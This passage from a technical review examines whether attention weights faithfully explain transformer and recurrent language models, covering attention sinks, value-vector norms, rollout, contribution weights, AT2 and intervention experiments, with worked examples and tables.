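All these tests change something and observe the result. A model may respond strangely to a change simply because it never met anything similar in training. Bastings and Filippova raise this problem for deleted words, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build it into a definition. They call a set of scores faithful only relative to a stated kind of intervention and a tolerance, and they require two things:

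- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effects of the interventions to within the tolerance.
- **Validity:** training exposed the model to such interventions or otherwise prepared it for them.

By this definition, ordinary gradients can fail on agreement because they measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, while people usually want to know the effect of removing a word. Leave-one-out can fail on validity. A paper that judges attention against either method may therefore be using an unfaithful standard.

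The validity condition matters most for experiments that overwrite attention. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights or searched for new ones, and Serrano and Smith set some of them to zero. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for these changes. During training, the gradient on a position's score is proportional to its attention weight, so if a position almost never receives attention, training may hardly have adjusted its score. Moving all the attention there tests a part of the model that normally has almost no influence.

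In the Yelp results described earlier, Vashishth and colleagues' model lost far more accuracy when uniform weights were imposed only at test time than when it was also trained with them. Some of the larger loss may have come from giving the model averages of hidden states unlike those it saw in training, rather than from missing information. Overwriting attention can thus exaggerate a model's dependence on the weights. It can also understate that dependence if the replacement weights happen to produce a similar output.

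Wiegreffe and Pinter avoided the problem by training a complete adversary, but this meant studying a different model. Madsen and colleagues instead trained a language model to fill in masked words, so that inputs with missing words are normal for it. Their definition favours their own model, and it may be too strict as a general rule, because an unfamiliar intervention can still reveal a real fault, especially if users might make the same change. But the definition requires researchers to state which change they mean, which most of the 2019 papers did not do.

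### Evidence for and against faithfulness

A heat map can support several claims, and a result that refutes one may be irrelevant to another. In the table, "blanking" means replacing a word with a marker that the model saw during training.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model took most of its average from this hidden state | A large weight on a state of ordinary length | A state so short that it adds little despite its weight |
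| The output depended on this word | Blanking the word changes the output | The output stays the same when the word is blanked, alone and together with words that repeat its information |
| The word supported the prediction | Blanking it lowers the predicted class's probability | Blanking it raises that probability, even with attention to the other words held in its original proportions |
| The whole ranking is right | The weights predict the order of the effects before anyone measures them | Another score predicts the same effects better |

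As the last row shows, disagreement with saliency, measured by a low tau, counts against attention only if saliency better predicts an effect that the user cares about. Researchers can test this by training a model on texts with random blanks, recording the predictions from attention, gradients and a random ranking, and then blanking the words to measure the effect. If attention predicts the effect no better than the random ranking, it is not a faithful guide to the effect of those words in that model, even if its heat maps look sensible.

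## From recurrent models to transformers: what attention weights show in current language models, 2020 to 2026

A recurrent classifier usually has one set of attention weights for each text. BERT-base, a small transformer, has 144 sets, and each contains a weight for every ordered pair of positions. A text of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore produces 1.44 million attention weights. That is too many to read, so anyone who draws a heat map for a transformer has to choose which weights to show or how to combine them. Much of the research since 2020 is about that choice and about what the weights leave out.

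### Self-attention

In self-attention, the positions of a text attend to one another. Each position i enters a layer with a vector xᵢ. The model multiplies it by three learned tables to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The attention score from position i to position j is qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of entries in a query. Softmax turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ as before, and the output at i is the weighted average of the values:

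oᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢₙvₙ

In a recurrent model, the same hidden state helps determine a position's attention weight and supplies its content. In a transformer, the key affects the weight and a separate value supplies the content, so a position can receive a large weight and contribute almost nothing.

Each layer contains several heads, which do this calculation in parallel with their own tables. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads. The model maps each head's output back to the size of xᵢ and adds the results to the vector it started with:

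new xᵢ = xᵢ + the sum of the heads' outputs at i

A small network then processes each position separately and adds its own result. Because each step adds to the old vector, information can pass through a layer along a residual path without any attention weight. BERT lets every position attend to every other. Models that write text one token at a time, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA, let a position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

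After a transformer's first layer, each position's vector already mixes information from different words, as an LSTM hidden state does. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each vector in BERT-base, on 408 examples averaging 58 tokens. A position's own token contributed a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed the most at 30% of positions.

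An attention weight on a position in a late layer is therefore not a weight on the word there, although the vector at that position still carries information about the word. Brunner and colleagues identified the original token from the last layer's vectors 93% of the time, using a learned linear map and a search for the nearest input token. The 10.7% share is also about six times what a token would have if all 58 contributed equally.

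### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative attention weights that left a classifier's output unchanged. Brunner and colleagues proved that such weights must exist for any attention head when the text is long enough. If a head's values have dᵥ entries, alternative weights have to reproduce dᵥ numbers and also sum to 1. That is dᵥ + 1 equations for n weights, which leaves at least

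n − dᵥ − 1

directions in which the weights can move. The review "pleasant, superb, overlong" is the smallest case: with one position score per word, 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 direction was free. BERT's heads have 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 directions free. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions gives another valid set of weights.

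The proof doesn't guarantee that the weights can change by much, and they may be almost fixed if nearly all the attention is on one position. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that the proof treats the weights as numbers that can be set freely, whereas a model has to compute them from queries and keys. Whether a model could produce the alternative weights depends heavily on the size of the keys. Wiegreffe and Pinter had objected to Jain and Wallace's search for a similar reason.

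Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output, and call the rest effective attention. For the three-word review, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and position scores of 1, 4 and −2, the effective weights are 0.06, 0.25 and −0.12. They still produce the weighted sum of 1.3, but one is negative and they add up to only 0.19. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* describes a different projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

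A drawback of effective attention is that many sets of weights can produce the same output, and it can't show which one the head used. Effective attention is the set with the smallest sum of squares, so it depends on the original weights only through the output. In the example, the effective weights are proportional to the position scores and don't reflect the 0.7 on "pleasant".

### The vector behind the weight

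A simpler correction keeps the original weights and multiplies each by the length of the vector it applies to, which is the value after the model has mapped it back to full size. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) applied this correction to BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found very large weights on the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06.

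They also returned to word alignment, using a transformer that translated German into English. The table gives alignment error rates in percent. As with recurrent decoders, one can assign the weights at each step either to the word the decoder is about to output or to the word it has just received as input.

| Score | Word about to be written | Word just read |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, average over layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
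| Weight × length, average over layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| Attention weight, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Weight × length, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |

Including the length helped in every comparison, and the best result had a lower error than the 28.4% of the statistical program fast-align. But assigning the best layer's weights to the word just read lowered the error by about 18 points, while including the length lowered it by only 5 or 6. Much of the apparent failure of attention in transformers came from using the wrong layer or matching the weights to the wrong word.

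### Attention sinks

Current language models often give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, regardless of that token's meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Its value vector is usually short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in five open-weight models, the median length of the first token's value vector was between 5% and 30% of the length of a typical value vector in the same head.

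*One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains why a head that attends mostly to a sink does almost nothing. A head's output can't be longer than the weighted sum of the values' lengths. If the sink gets 0.9 of the attention and its value has length 0.1, while the other values have length 1, the output has length at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. The residual path then carries the old vector forward with little change. Softmax forces the weights to sum to 1, so a head with nothing to add must still place its attention somewhere, and it can place it on the sink.

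Deleting the first token from the heat map and rescaling the remaining weights can make the map more misleading. If the first token is a sink with a weight of 0.9 and another word has 0.08, rescaling turns the 0.08 into 0.8, although the head may have contributed almost nothing to the output.

The first token is not always the only sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that, after layer 22 of DeepSeek-14B, two tokens from the chat template began to behave like the first token. Some sinks also affect the output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. Even a short value vector can have an effect if nearly every position attends to it, because the head then adds roughly the same vector everywhere. *On the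 Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes this as a shared bias and reports that turning the heads' outputs towards it improved performance.

### Contribution weights

Length leaves out direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore multiply three factors:

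contribution of j = αⱼ × (length of vⱼ / length of o) × cos(o, vⱼ)

Here o is the output, and the cosine is negative if the value points against it. The contributions within a head sum to 1, like attention weights, but some can be negative. In the invented example below, each value is a single number and the output is −0.4 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.

| Token | Value | Attention weight | Weight × length | Contribution |
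|---|---|---|---|---|
| first token (sink) | −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| superb | 8 | 0.15 | 1.20 | +1.20 |
| film | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | +0.20 |

The sink receives most of the attention and weakens what the other tokens contribute. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that real sinks work this way, suppressing the small, poorly directed updates that would otherwise build up when a head attends weakly to many tokens.

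Researchers compared raw attention weights, two versions of weight times length, and contribution weights on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They ranked the positions by each score, set the values of the highest- or lowest-ranked ones to zero in every layer, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. If a score is good, zeroing the top positions should make predictions much worse, and zeroing the bottom ones should have little effect. Contribution weights did best for every model and removal rate, on mathematics problems and on web text, and raw attention did worst.

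They did not remove sinks, because removing them harms a model so much that the attention-based scores would have been at a disadvantage. Raw attention still lost the comparison, even though leaving out sinks helped it. However, the test also favours contribution weights, because setting a value to zero removes exactly the vector that a contribution weight measures, and Ju and colleagues showed that explanation methods tend to do best on tests that resemble them. The test also concerns positions inside the model, and after 20 or 30 layers of mixing, a position's contribution is not necessarily that of the word at that position.

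### Attention, gradients and LIME in one layer

For a small enough transformer, one can work out exactly how attention differs from saliency. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a classifier with one layer of several heads. A special token at the start attends to the text, and the output is a linear function of what it collects. In the notation used for recurrent classifiers, the gradient for token t is the average over the heads of

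αₜ(u + (zₜ − z̄)g)

Here zₜ is the position score in that head, and z̄ is the attention-weighted average of these scores. The vector u gives the effect of the token's content, and g gives the token's effect on the attention weights. This expression has the same form as the gradient for a hidden state in a recurrent classifier, so with a single head, every token's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. Several heads weaken the link between attention weights and gradients. If two heads each give a word a weight of 0.6 but have opposite vectors u, the content terms cancel while the average attention is still 0.6.

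They also derived what LIME computes for this model when it hides words by replacing them with a placeholder. For long texts without repeated words, LIME's score for token t is approximately

1.5 × the average over the heads of (αₜzₜ − αₜ′zₜ′)

where the primes mark the values for the placeholder. With one head and a placeholder whose position score is zero, this is proportional to αₜzₜ, the contribution to the sum. For the three-word review the contributions were 0.7, 0.8 and −0.2, so LIME would rank "superb" above "pleasant" and give "overlong" a negative score.

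Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more useful insights than attention weights. Their formulas show that the weights omit the sign and everything the model does with a value afterwards. But in this model, multiplying the attention weights by the position scores gives nearly the same ranking as LIME, without running LIME. The result therefore supports combining attention weights with position scores rather than ignoring them. It also depends on the model having no residual path and no further layers.

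### Combining weights across layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention in a deep model back to the input words. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer and adds the residual path by assuming that half of each new vector comes from the old one:

A = 0.5 × attention weights + 0.5 × identity matrix

Multiplying these matrices from layer to layer adds up all the paths from an input word to a later position, with each path contributing the product of its weights.

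Suppose a two-layer model classifies "not good" using the output at a special token, C. In the first layer, the attention weight from "good" to "not" is 0.8. In the second, the weight from C to "good" is also 0.8. The table gives the other rows and weights, and its adjusted figures include the residual path.

| Attention from | to C | to "not" | to "good" | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, layer 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
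| "not", layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
| "good", layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.55 |
| C, layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 |

The rollout from C to "not" is

0.55 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.23

and from C to "good" it is

0.55 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.25

In the last layer's heat map, "good" appears eight times as important as "not". Rollout gives the two words nearly equal importance, because most of the information that "good" received in the first layer came from "not".

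Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each word. The value of a path is then its smallest weight instead of the product of its weights. In the example, both words get 0.5.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" (2020) tested rollout and flow, two scores that combine attention across layers, on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. In the last layer, raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The first layer's raw weights, which apply to word representations that don't yet contain information from other words, reached 0.69, so for this task they were about as good as the scores that combine all six layers.

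The advantage nearly vanished on DistilBERT trained to classify film reviews, where the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The weak agreement between attention and saliency in recurrent classifiers thus also appears in transformers, and rollout doesn't remove it. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also criticises the evaluation for comparing rollout only with raw attention and not with other methods of assigning relevance.

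Rollout does not use the value vectors, so it counts attention to a sink in full. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models that attend only backwards, rollout is also biased towards early tokens unless corrected, because more positions can attend to them. In a current language model, both problems inflate the first token's score.

### Learning which heads to trust

Rollout gives every head the same say. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn from data how much each head's weights should count. Their method, AT2, scores a sentence or token s in the prompt as

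score(s) = θ₁a₁(s) + θ₂a₂(s) + …

with one term for each head in the model. Here aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to s, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θₕ is a learned coefficient. If two heads give one sentence 0.1 and 0.7 of their attention and another sentence 0.5 and 0.1, plain averaging favours the first sentence, 0.4 to 0.3. With coefficients of 1 and 0.1, the scores are 0.17 and 0.51, and the second sentence wins.

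To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and made 32 versions of each text, keeping each part with a probability of one half. For each version, they recorded the probability of the model's original response. They then adjusted the coefficients until the total score of the remaining parts correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of that response. The procedure takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times, but it only has to be done once per model.

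AT2 was tested on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which answered questions about documents or summarised them. It was also tested on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, where it had to find which of the model's written thoughts had influenced the final answer. One measure was how far removing the five highest-scoring parts lowered the probability of the response. The other was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals.

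AT2 consistently did better on both than averaged attention or the size of the gradient. It was roughly as accurate as a method that fits a new linear model for every response after many removals. Averaged attention was especially poor for Phi-3.5-mini, yet AT2 worked well on that model too, so the weights did contain the information and averaging had obscured it. For instance, when Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the distances of field goals in a football match, one head attended strongly to the three distances in the text, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

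AT2's speed weakens Bastings and Filippova's argument that attention has no great practical advantage over saliency. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, AT2 was more than eight times as fast as a backward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions also worked about as well as those learned for the task. The comparison with saliency is narrow, though, because the only gradient method tested used the gradient's size, which has no sign.

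AT2 is faithful to the extent that it predicts the effects of removing text from the input, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured on new examples. Accurate predictions don't make any one head's heat map faithful. A head can have a large coefficient because its weights rise and fall with a sentence's influence, even if other heads carry the information. The removals also block all attention to a token, which did not happen in the models' ordinary training.

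### Changing attention in trained language models

Researchers have to change attention to find out whether it produces an effect, and one way is to switch off whole heads. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) report that Michel and colleagues (2019) removed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed little. Some heads with high attention weights could be dispensed with, and some inconspicuous heads were critical. Kadem and Zheng caution that removing one head can understate its importance if another performs the same function.

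In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights rather than removing heads. They wanted to know whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model retain information from earlier in a text, and whether more attention to them would help. They added a constant to the attention score of every such token before the softmax, in all layers and heads. The largest constant, 2, raised average attention to these tokens by 16 to 24% in relative terms. In OPT-1.3B, for example, the average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131.

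| Model | Runs with different random seeds | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | none |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | none |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | harm of up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | gains averaging 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens, losses averaging 0.3 at 40 to 90 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but doesn't cause it. They argue that function words matter because of what the model computes at their positions, not because of the attention they receive. In their tests, inserting commas at clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random words. They count this as support, but concede that the random words also went into different places.

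The experiment is weaker evidence than this conclusion needs. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4. If the other scores stay the same, a rise of only 16 to 24% would mean that function words already had about 80% of the attention, so the measured shift is oddly small. They checked it only at a distance of five tokens, not at the longer distances where they report no effect. It is also unclear how far the outcome measures behaviour. They report it as a change in "degradation", and their formula for degradation is the fall in average attention with distance:

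degradation at distance d = 1 − (attention at d / attention at 5)

If they used the same formula here, the results show how the attention curve changed and not whether the predictions did.

A separate experiment does measure behaviour. Each prompt stated four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The table gives the results at a distance of 80 tokens.

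| Model | Degradation of attention | Right name ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

In Dangal and Shakya's figures, the model whose attention fell least retrieved the most names. This is what degradation would predict, although they write that the gap between LLaMA and OPT is the opposite. Three models of different sizes and designs can't establish a link either way. Changes within a single model are better evidence for their view. OPT's success rate rose from 36% at a distance of 10 to 84% at a distance of 80, although its average attention fell over the same range. But increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, as they acknowledge.

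### Recurrent findings that still need a test

The move to transformers has not settled the dispute. *Interpreting what Attention Mechanisms "Know" in Language Models* (Vidhanaarachchi, Nugaliyadde and colleagues, 2026) reviews 191 studies from 2016 to 2025 and finds conflicting views on whether attention weights are faithful. It sorts the studies into those that display the weights, those that test what linguistic knowledge attention contains, and those that intervene in the model, and it treats the three as complementary. Interventions matter most for judging faithfulness, however, because the weights can form a clear picture or follow a grammatical pattern even when the output depends on something else.

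In their strongest test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model that gave the same outputs with different attention. None of the experiments above does this for a language model with billions of parameters, but results from small transformers suggest that it may be possible. Lopardo and colleagues cite work on a language of nested brackets, where ordinary training produced very different solutions and an accurate model could include a layer with nearly random attention. Pruthi and colleagues also trained a transformer to classify reviews accurately with attention weights that hid the words it used. It is still unknown whether a company could do the same with a large language model, and how much performance it would lose.

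The proofs for the two-stage account of training cover models with one attention layer, and Snell and colleagues tested the account by retraining recurrent models with uniform attention. Using uniform attention in a deep transformer would prevent every layer from selecting information, since information moves between positions only through attention. A cleaner test would save copies of a language model throughout training and check the account's prediction that the value vectors of informative tokens become useful before heads begin to attend to them. Attention sinks complicate this prediction because heads learn to attend to these tokens even though they contribute almost nothing.
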